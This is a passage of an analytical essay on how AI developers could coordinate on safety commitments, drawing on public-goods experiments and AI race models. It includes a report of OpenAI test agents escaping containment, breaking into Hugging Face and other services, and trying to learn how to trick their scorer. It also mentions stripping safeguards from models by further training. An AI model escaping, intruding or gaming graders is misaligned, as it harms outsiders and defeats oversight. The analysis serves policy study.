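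This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from equilibrium theory. With the wide range, the summed game has no symmetric equilibrium in which players contribute, because one person's extra tokens barely change the probability of success. In the weakest-link game, each player remains pivotal, and any common contribution from 10 to 20 is an equilibrium. But players must then settle on one level, and the others can't make up for a player who guesses too low.

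Average contributions hardly changed, so most people didn't give up. The wide range of possible thresholds accounts for part of the fall from 90% to 15%, because even if all ten players had still given 15, their chance of meeting a threshold between 10 and 20 would have been 55%. The rest of the fall came from a small minority. In the weakest-link game with the wide range, 5% of players gave nothing. At that rate, a random group of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one such player, which matches the 40% of groups that were certain to fail because somebody had given less than the lowest possible threshold.

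Uncertainty can also make groups fail when contributions are summed. Barrett and Dannenberg ran a very similar summed game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with the threshold representing the point at which climate change becomes catastrophic. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* reports that their groups succeeded 80% of the time with a known threshold and 7% with an uncertain one. In a 2014 follow-up, even a narrow range of possible thresholds reduced success to zero.

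The two sets of results seem to differ because of whether players kept their pledges. Players pledged about as much in the 2014 experiment as in the later study, but contributed only about half of it. In the later study, contributions roughly matched pledges on average. One possible reason is that Barrett and Dannenberg's players had five practice rounds, in which they could see others break their promises. The later participants played without any feedback, so they had no such reason for distrust. If that explanation is right, experience can help or harm cooperation, depending on what people learn about one another.

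### What pledges and votes add

In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, every participant first played a round without pledges. When the weakest-link threshold was known, 30% of groups succeeded in that round, compared with 90% after pledging. In the summed version, the rate rose from 30% to 60%. Pledges helped much less in weakest-link groups with the wide range, where members could agree on a common level but still not know whether it was high enough. Their average chance of success rose only from 2% to 15%.

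A pledge is also more believable when breaking it brings less benefit. With a known threshold, 77% of weakest-link players gave exactly what they had pledged, compared with 52% in the summed version. Communication works best when it runs in both directions. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-player stag hunt in which each player earned 1,000 if both took a risk, while playing safe guaranteed 800. Two-way messages eliminated the many coordination failures that remained when only one player could send messages. The benefit may be smaller in larger groups, however. Alberti and Cartwright cite an experiment in which communication improved cooperation less and less as groups grew from 2 members to 15.

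A unanimous vote gives members another kind of assurance, because they can reject a bad deal after seeing what everyone has offered. *Ex interim voting* (Fischer and Nicklisch, 2006) tested this with an ordinary public good. Each of five players had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member. After seeing all the contributions, the group voted on whether to go ahead. If it voted no, the contributors got their tokens back, less a fee of one token each. Some groups needed a unanimous vote, others needed a majority, and in a third set the project always went ahead. Participants played ten rounds in one group and ten more in another.

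Unanimity produced the highest contributions, and the share of very generous players held steady. Under the other rules, more and more people gave nothing. When projects went ahead, members also earned most under unanimity. But groups under unanimity rejected so many projects that their average earnings over all rounds were lower than under either other rule, although the gap was clear only in the later rounds.

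Members who had given more than their share were especially likely to vote no. If one player gives 20 tokens and the others give 5 each, the project returns 16 to everyone. The generous player would have 16 tokens if the project is approved and 19 if it is rejected, so that player does better by rejecting it. Each of the others would fall from 31 to 19. People were about as likely to vote yes under majority rule as under unanimity, so the unanimity rule was the main cause of the rejections. Five members who are each 90% likely to agree would approve 59% of projects under unanimity and 99% under majority rule.

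*An Experimental Analysis of Public Goods Provision Mechanisms with and without Unanimity* (Banks, Plott and Porter, 1986) similarly found that requiring unanimity made both direct contributions and an auction less efficient ways to fund a public good.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Alberti and Cartwright, whose groups also failed in many early rounds because members disagreed. Their agreement rule didn't raise success over the whole session, but it helped once players had found a division they could all accept. Those players had an obvious division available because the good was all-or-nothing and had a known price, whereas Fischer and Nicklisch's players had no set price to divide and could vote only on offers already made. Fischer and Nicklisch suggest that unanimity should give the best long-run results if members have another way to broker an agreement.

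### From students to companies

There are about as many main American frontier developers as there were players in the more successful experiments, and they deal with one another repeatedly and can make public pledges. Those conditions are favourable, but developers don't know how much restraint would prevent a catastrophe. A written standard could make coordination easier by specifying what each company must do, but the standard might still not be strict enough. Ten students who all gave 15 tokens under the wide range would have coordinated perfectly and still faced a 45% chance of losing €15 each.

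Companies would also find it harder to learn from failure. Alberti and Cartwright's groups could fail repeatedly because they lost only a possible gain each time. Negotiators can likewise reject several draft agreements and lose little more than time, but the failure of an agreement already in force could mean a serious accident. Alberti and Cartwright's game also gave full refunds, whereas a lapse clause would give a developer that had paused only a partial one. Bolle and Spiller's results suggest that a small group can manage without refunds, but their players knew exactly what a failed contribution would cost.

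Students in these experiments earned modest sums, from an average of £6.13 in Alberti and Cartwright's to about €23 in Bolle and Spiller's. Larger stakes wouldn't necessarily make companies less cooperative, because the incentives in these games depend on the cost of contributing relative to the benefit. The students were told both numbers, but developers have to estimate them and may disagree about how likely a disaster is and how much a delay would cost. None of these experiments included a player who would have been better off if the good had never existed. Bolle and Spiller say it is too early to draw conclusions about behaviour outside the laboratory.

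In Alberti and Cartwright's game, a computer also enforced the rules by withholding the good whenever the lists differed, so no group could go ahead without a dissenting member. Alberti and Cartwright compare this with European Union budget decisions, which need every member state's consent. They contrast it with climate policy, where Europe can cut its emissions whatever the United States does. AI safeguards are closer to the climate case, because a company can install them without its rivals' permission. The later success of the full-agreement groups is therefore relevant mainly to commitments with a lapse clause that companies would really carry out.

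These games also lacked commercial rivalry. A developer that stays out of a slowdown can take customers from its rivals, but a student who stayed out could at most share in a benefit that went to every member, such as the €0.05 that each token earned in the game with uncertain thresholds.

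## How much protection one non-adopter removes

In the laboratory, the experimenters set how much a group lost when one member stayed out. For AI developers, the loss depends on how a particular harm comes about, so the same company's absence can matter a great deal for one harm and hardly at all for another.

### Three ways for efforts to combine

Hirshleifer's 1983 article compared three kinds of good, including weakest-link goods such as the island's sea wall. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city's defences. If the city has a single wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, the good is a sum. If attackers will climb over the wall at its lowest point, the good is a weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the good is a best shot, whose level equals the largest single effort.

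Suppose each of five builders owes ten days' work and one does nothing.

| How efforts combine | Protection if all five work | Protection if one stays out | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| Weakest link | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Best shot | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last column gives the voided share, v, the fraction of a commitment's full benefit that is lost when one participant stays out. A v of 100% means that participant's absence removes the entire benefit.

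Varian shows that adding participants makes a sum good more reliable but a weakest-link good less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work unusually burdensome. However, *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that when players moved one after another, they free rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, as theory predicts.

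*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) draws a similar distinction for AI, between outcomes that depend on a single actor and outcomes that depend on some combination of actors. A joint safety commitment may involve both kinds of outcome. Varian notes that many systems mix his three cases.

### Accidents inside one company

A developer loses control of a system when the system acts outside its set limits and the developer fails to stop it, as when an agent breaks out of a test environment. Each company's precautions against such accidents work on its own computers whether or not its rivals take any. Total protection is therefore close to the sum of what each company's precautions provide, so one non-adopter removes roughly its own share.

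In a hypothetical example, five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period. Safeguards cut a developer's risk to 0.2%. With no adopters, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

| Developers that adopt the safeguards | Chance of at least one disaster | Share of the full benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 21% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 41% |
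| 2 | 6.3% | 61% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 81% |
| 0 | 9.6% | 100% |

The full benefit is the fall from 9.6% to 1.0%. One non-adopter removes 1.8 percentage points of it, so v is about 21%. Each further non-adopter removes roughly another fifth.

Companies choose their safeguards before they know the outcome, and at that stage each safeguard removes a separate piece of the risk. If the harm is worldwide, it is fair to call the outcome a weakest link, because everyone is safe only when all five developers avoid disaster.

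The reply becomes much stronger as the danger grows. Suppose safeguards still cut each developer's risk to a tenth, but the risk without them is 20% instead of 2%. One non-adopter then voids 29% of the benefit. If the risk without safeguards is 50%, it voids 49%, and if the risk is 90%, it voids 89%, because that one developer will probably cause the disaster by itself. People who think an unprotected frontier developer is almost certain to lose control of its systems therefore have good reason to regard the commitment as nearly all-or-nothing, but people who put the risk at a few per cent do not.

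If the non-adopter is far less capable than the others, with a risk of 0.5% that safeguards would have cut to 0.05%, its absence removes only 6% of the benefit. But a non-adopter can also become more dangerous than it was before the agreement. It might speed up to exploit its rivals' restraint, or win their customers and so run its systems in more places.

| Non-adopter's own risk | Total risk with four adopters | Voided share |
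|---|---|---|
| 2% (unchanged) | 2.8% | 21% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 55% |
| 8.9% | 9.6% | 100% |

The non-adopter would have to become more than four times as dangerous as it was to void the agreement's whole benefit. Beyond that point, the world would be worse off than with no agreement. Whether a developer is likely to become that dangerous depends on what it gains from staying out while its rivals hold back.

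### What the Hugging Face break-in shows about accidents

The best-documented accident so far happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when its AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents also entered four accounts on four other services. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test so that they could trick it.

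Hugging Face had no part in the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, and the company had to rebuild the affected machines. It published this on 16 July without knowing whose agents the intruders were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

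One developer's failure can therefore harm outsiders, as the classification assumes. The incident also fits the sum because better containment at Anthropic or Google could not have kept OpenAI's agents in, and OpenAI's failure did not weaken anyone else's containment. But this is one case with limited damage, and a disaster large enough to threaten everyone might unfold differently.

The victim's own defences mattered too. Hugging Face has since fixed the weaknesses in its dataset processing that let the agents in, and its staff had begun to contain the intrusion before OpenAI contacted the company. An outsider can get some protection against a careless developer, like the owner in Brooks's example who walls off half an island. The example with five developers leaves this out, so it overstates the harm from a non-adopter whose accidents others can contain.

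### When the risks are not independent

The sum also depends on the developers' accidents having separate causes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes a weakness shared by AI labs, which can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments with current systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety and AI ethics, quotes a related worry that agents built partly from the same components "could have common vulnerabilities and failure modes". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same point about products built on a small number of downloadable models. A flaw in one of those models can cause failures in many products at once, and nobody can force the products' makers to install a fix.

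Suppose half of each developer's 2% risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a possible flaw in a training method that all five use. If the flaw is real, it leads to disaster at any company without safeguards. If all five adopt the safeguards, both parts of the risk fall to a tenth. One non-adopter now voids 34% of the benefit instead of 21%. If the shared flaw accounts for the whole risk, one non-adopter voids all of the benefit, because one unprotected company is enough to cause the disaster when the flaw is real.

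However, it matters what the companies share. Suppose their accidents have separate causes but they all rely on the same safeguard, which works perfectly nine times out of ten and otherwise fails everywhere at once. The voided share is still 21%, so a common safeguard can leave all the adopters exposed together without making the non-adopter any more important.

It is unclear which kind of sharing is more common among frontier developers. Their models rely on similar training methods, which suggests the models would misbehave in similar ways. But the developers use those models in different products, under different rules and on different computers, and the agents at OpenAI escaped by exploiting a particular piece of software on its network. An intermediate value of v therefore seems more plausible than either extreme.

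### Pressure on rivals to hurry

A non-adopter can make the adopters more dangerous if they cut corners to keep up with it. If every developer matched the fastest one, the group would be only as restrained as its least restrained member, and pacing would be a weakest-link good. But rivals don't have to match the fastest developer, and how closely they would depends partly on commercial incentives.

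*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. When the labs race, each uses 50% of its computing power for this purpose, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the 75% figure from a published scenario and doesn't present it as an estimate. If all three labs followed a rule that maximised their joint profits, the share of computing power would fall to 0.06% and the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

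Gan then lets one lab slow to 0.06% alone. Its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule achieves. Gan correctly concludes that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. But one lab is only a third of the industry, so 27% is not far below its proportional share, whereas its restraint would have achieved nothing if safety were a weakest-link good.

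Gan doesn't report the opposite case, in which two labs slow down and one does not, but the model's formula gives the result. The industry's total hazard, or cumulative rate of catastrophe, is the average of the three labs' hazards, and a total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If two labs slow to 0.06% and the third stays at 50%, the chance of catastrophe is about 39%, and the non-adopter voids 49% of the benefit. If the third lab speeds up to 95%, the most the model allows, it voids 57%. So even at this high level of danger, at least 40% of the benefit remains when one lab refuses to slow down.

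This calculation assumes that the two adopters keep their promise. Gan argues that such a voluntary pledge would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. How rivals respond to small changes in speed also depends on the assumed size of the prize. They slow down when it is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and speed up when it is small.

The protection lost to one non-adopter depends heavily on how the adopters react. Suppose that, in the five-developer example, the non-adopter's risk stays at 2%, but competition with it leads the four adopters to weaken their safeguards, so that each one's risk rises from 0.2% to 1%. The share of the benefit voided then rises from 21% to 56%. It reaches 100% only if the adopters become as careless as if they had never signed.

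Openness might relieve the pressure. In Gan's model, if all three labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that in practice publication is delayed and also helps foreign rivals. The model also considers only catastrophes in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, so the result doesn't account for people who would misuse what the labs publish.

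### Misuse of downloadable models

A criminal needs only one willing supplier. Protection against misuse therefore resembles protection against hijacking, which *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* gives as an example of a weakest-link good. The easiest supplier to exploit may be the developer of an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run or alter a copy.

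The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that closed and open-weight models can both have safeguards against harmful requests, but that users can remove them much more easily from an open-weight model, for example by training it further on harmful tasks or deleting the code that blocks such uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it, whereas copies of an open-weight model spread quickly and irreversibly, and nobody can monitor them all.

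For misuse, v is the share of people the safeguards would have stopped who turn to the non-adopter instead. Suppose 100 people seek help with a serious crime, and safeguards at all five developers would stop 90 of them. If 60 of those 90 can obtain and use the unprotected model, the non-adopter voids two-thirds of the benefit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that many users will probably lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. The people who switch are therefore likely to be the most dangerous, so counting people would understate the loss.

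A developer that causes harm may have good intentions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies an idea called the unilateralist's curse to AI companies. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the chance that at least one takes it by mistake rises with their number. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance of at least one harmful release would be 41%.

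Misuse may not be a pure weakest-link problem, mainly because the unprotected model may not be capable enough for the crime. In July 2026, American and British government institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test measured whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reportedly scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). An attacker who needed the abilities of the top models could not get them by switching to Kimi K3.

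That protection lasts months rather than years. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (*Open-weight models*), and measured an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026. AISI then found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well at breaking into three simulated computer networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the head start for abilities at that level was about five months.

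The voided share for misuse therefore changes over time. When only closed models have a dangerous ability, a developer of less capable open-weight models voids almost nothing by staying out. Once its model catches up, the developer can void most of the benefit. The months before then have lasting value if people use them well, for instance by fixing the software flaws that the new models can find. They are less useful against dangers that take society longer to address.

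In some areas there may be hardly any delay. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025. The test covered practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from two Chinese companies performed comparably. These results suggest that closed models had little of this knowledge that open-weight models lacked, though a good score doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon.

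Closed models also have gaps in their safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restrictions on open-weight models address only one route to misuse. It cites researchers who removed the safeguards from both an open-weight model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by training them further. Many companies sell this kind of training as a service. If adopters leave this route open, determined attackers have less need of the non-adopter's model. The non-adopter then removes less protection, but only because the commitment provided less to begin with. A company that sells further training can still screen the data or cut off a customer, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

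A different objection is that the model most open to misuse can also help defenders, as happened after the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators first asked leading closed models to analyse the records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. If every developer had refused such requests, Hugging Face would have understood the attack more slowly. Hugging Face said that this was no argument against safeguards on closed models, and OpenAI has since given it access to models for defensive work. Adopters can therefore meet much of this objection by making exceptions for vetted users, although a small company under attack may not have time to apply.

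A developer that publishes a model's weights can still take precautions. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, though AISI's results show that a great deal of ability remained. Removing dangerous material from the training data may be more promising, because it leaves less for a user to restore. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites recent evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly, but judges protective techniques for open-weight models immature overall. A commitment that covered what a model learns, as well as how it responds to requests, would give developers of open-weight models a way to join.

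### Safety research that anyone can use

If one company works out how to detect a model that is hiding its intentions and publishes the method, every other company can use it. Such a discovery is a best-shot good, meaning that the group needs only one success, so a developer that does no safety research reduces the benefit very little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, makers of closed models frequently adopt protective techniques that others developed on open-weight models, and improvements in closed systems often inform open research.

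Nobody knows in advance which team will succeed, so a missing team still lowers the chance that any will. Suppose five developers each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem. Together they have an 83% chance, which falls to 76% without one of them, so the voided share is about 9% of the original chance. It would be much higher if the missing developer had by far the best researchers, or if the problem required access to models that only that developer had.

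After the July break-in, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the two outside groups all published reports that any developer can read, including one that has signed no commitment. Forlini quotes OpenAI's hope that the lessons would help the wider industry strengthen containment and monitoring. But the reports lower the risk of an accident only at the companies that act on them, so the protection from installing safeguards adds up company by company, as in the worked example.

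## How rivalry gives developers a reason to stay out

A developer that stays out of a commitment loses part of the shared protection but avoids the expense of complying. It may also take business from rivals that hold back, or gain a technical lead over them, a temptation the farmers on the sea dyke did not face.

### When adopting pays

Let b be the value of a commitment to one developer if every developer keeps it, and c the cost to that developer of keeping it. Suppose all the others adopt unconditionally, meaning that they will keep their promises whatever this developer does. If it adopts too, it gains b − c. If it stays out, the fraction v of the benefit disappears, but the developer avoids the cost and collects the stay-out gain, s. Adopting is at least as good as staying out if

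b − c ≥ (1 − v) × b + s

which simplifies to

v × b ≥ c + s

The left side is the protection the developer would lose by staying out, and the right side is what it would save and win. The table shows the results for a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3.

| Voided share (v) | Stay-out gain (s) | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | Adopt |
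| 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | Adopt |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | Stay out |
| 0.56 | 0 | 7 | 4.4 | Adopt |
| 0.56 | 5 | 7 | 9.4 | Stay out |
| 0.21 | 0 | 7 | 7.9 | Stay out |

If one non-adopter would void the whole commitment, this developer would lose protection worth 10 by staying out and save 3. It therefore refuses only if it could win more than 7 from its rivals, and adopts if it could win 5. If one non-adopter would void only 21% of the benefit, the figure for accidents at five similar companies, the developer would lose protection worth 2.1 and still save 3. It then refuses even if it can win nothing from its rivals.

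If all five developers reason this way, none adopts, and each ends up with 0 instead of 7, as in the drainage fund. Developers have a reason to cooperate when one refusal voids the whole benefit, but partial protection brings back free riding. This is a problem for anyone designing a commitment, because signatories would like it to survive one refusal, but that also makes it easier to refuse.

A developer has more reason to adopt a safeguard that costs less. If the safeguard costs 1 instead of 3 and the voided share is 0.21, the developer adopts it as long as the stay-out gain is at most 1.1. This may be why companies take some of the less costly precautions on their own but say they can't slow down alone.

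The condition also depends on the others adopting unconditionally. If their commitments had a credible clause making them lapse when any developer declined to adopt, a non-adopter would have no restraint to exploit, so a developer would adopt whenever b is at least c. The calculation treats adoption as a single decision, with no later retaliation.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That distinction is reasonable if safe practices cost little and one careless developer endangers everyone. But adopting a safe practice is also a prisoner's dilemma when the voided share is 0.21 and the cost is 3.

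### Why cutting corners wins races

Models of AI races explain why a developer can gain by staying out of a safety commitment. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

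A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a rival's success is as good as the team's own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

In a race among five teams with a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team has a 20% chance of winning if all choose full safety. If one team alone cuts its safety to 60%, then under the model's formulas its chance of winning rises to 60%, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 20% to 36%. That team is better off, even though the whole group now faces a 24% chance of disaster.

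The other teams have the same incentive, so safety falls further. Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium by weighing the effects of a small extra cut in safety. The cut makes a team more likely to win, which matters more when enmity is high. It also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two effects balance at

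safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. In the example, safety falls to 20%, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With only two teams it is 50%. Halving the enmity cuts it to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

In this model, each team calculates its best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that companies copy whichever approach is doing well. An unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a disaster and lose everything. When the prize is close, it outweighs anything the companies earn along the way. The table shows what a developer gains in that case, per unit of time, in a two-company race. The prize counts as 1, and p is the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster.

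| This developer | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 33%. But a company that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being safe only if p is above 78%. When p is between those figures, both companies would prefer a safe race, yet imitation leads them to an unsafe one.

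With five companies, the upper figure rises to 94%, because a safe company gets a share of the prize only if all four rivals are also safe, while a lone unsafe company takes the whole prize. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. Han and colleagues get the same thresholds when it also hurts the others, because a safe company that has already lost the race has little left to lose.

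### How much of the race is commercial

A developer may refuse to slow down because it bears only part of the danger it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan separates these motives in the model of three racing labs, where delay is useful because safety research continues in the meantime. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the cumulative rate of catastrophe by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. In the main scenario, the hurdle has three parts.

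| Reason to hurry | Addition to the hurdle (percentage points per month) |
|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25 |
| Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50 |
| Arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |
| Total | 8.3 |

Under a common rule on speed, only the 0.25 remains, because the labs together take the whole hazard into account and none can overtake another. Bearing only a third of the hazard corresponds to a low voided share, while competition for the prize produces the gain from staying out. The competition looks about fifteen times as important as bearing only part of the hazard.

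However, Gan chose the 7.5 to fit an assumption rather than measuring it in a market. The scenario assumes that racing labs devote half of their computing power to making AI more capable, and 7.5 is the strength of contest that would make them do so. A contest of that strength doesn't require a winner-take-all market, since a lab with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals would have a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if it had no lead.

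The two motives also reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to any private gain, including the prize. Removing the contest alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If the labs first count all the hazard they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then provides only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

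If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the figures become 69%, 20% and an average of 44%. Commercial rivalry is then no longer the larger cause, and making each lab bear more of the harm it risks matters relatively more.

Promises about safeguards do not stop labs from racing. Gan tested this by raising the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% when the labs also followed a common rule on speed. The fall was limited partly because the labs responded to the extra safety by racing harder, raising the share they spent on capability from 50% to 75%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, to reduce risk without slowing the race.

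### People and language models in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this kind of rivalry on people recruited online. The 340 participants who finished played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

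| This player | Opponent plays safe | Opponent plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These were the payoffs for a single round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

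From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the two higher levels and found no significant difference. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

The rules may explain why even a 90% maximum deterred so few people. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. If the player also plays safe in every round, they tie and the player earns 59 units. A single unsafe round is enough to win outright and carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so a player who takes that risk can expect about 99 units. Developers may face a similar temptation if a small breach of a commitment would put them ahead.

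Players had more than twice the odds of choosing the unsafe option if their opponent had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely when both players had just played safe, but this link was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

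If developers copy one another's lapses, a non-adopter removes more protection than its own share. But the experiment can't show whether the risk of losing shared protection would restrain them, because the players had no shared protection to lose. Players were rewarded for beating a cautious rival, and a careless player endangered only their own earnings.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. It was 56% for humans and ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

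Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. The pattern reversed when its instructions described an executive with a strong taste for risk.

A separate check raises doubts about how well such models follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The experiments are better evidence about these particular models than about AI companies.

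### Unequal companies, investors and beliefs

The values of b, c, s and v differ between developers. If a developer is far behind the frontier, its absence may void only 6% of a commitment's protection against accidents, as in the earlier example. With a benefit of 10, it loses only 0.6 by staying out, and its rivals' restraint gives it a chance to catch up. It therefore has little reason to join while its absence matters least, and it may be used to staying out by the time its models are dangerous.

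A developer with a clear lead can take more precautions than one in a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows how capable the others are, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows 40% safety and a lead of 0.5 allows full safety.

The average danger also rises when teams know their rivals' capabilities. In the example with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 83% for five teams, and from 50% to 67% for two. A testing regime that revealed who was ahead could increase the danger in the same way, although developers need some information about one another to check that everyone is keeping a promise.

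The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. In Gan's model, the hurdle for accepting a month of delay is 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. It rises because each extra lab gives the others another rival to beat, and each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, though competition law might be an obstacle.

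Unlike individual contributors, who spend their own money, a chief executive also answers to investors. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown would affect many people who have no role in the decision. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year. According to Berkowitz, he said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

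Investors don't all want the same thing, however. A shareholder in a single developer profits when that company takes customers from a cautious rival. An investor who owns shares in all the developers gains much less, because one holding rises as another falls, and a catastrophe would damage them all.

Developers also disagree about how much danger a commitment would remove. Gan cites two estimates of a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI develops at full speed with little safety effort, but a forecasting group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10%. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them overstates the disagreement, but companies could still value the same commitment very differently.

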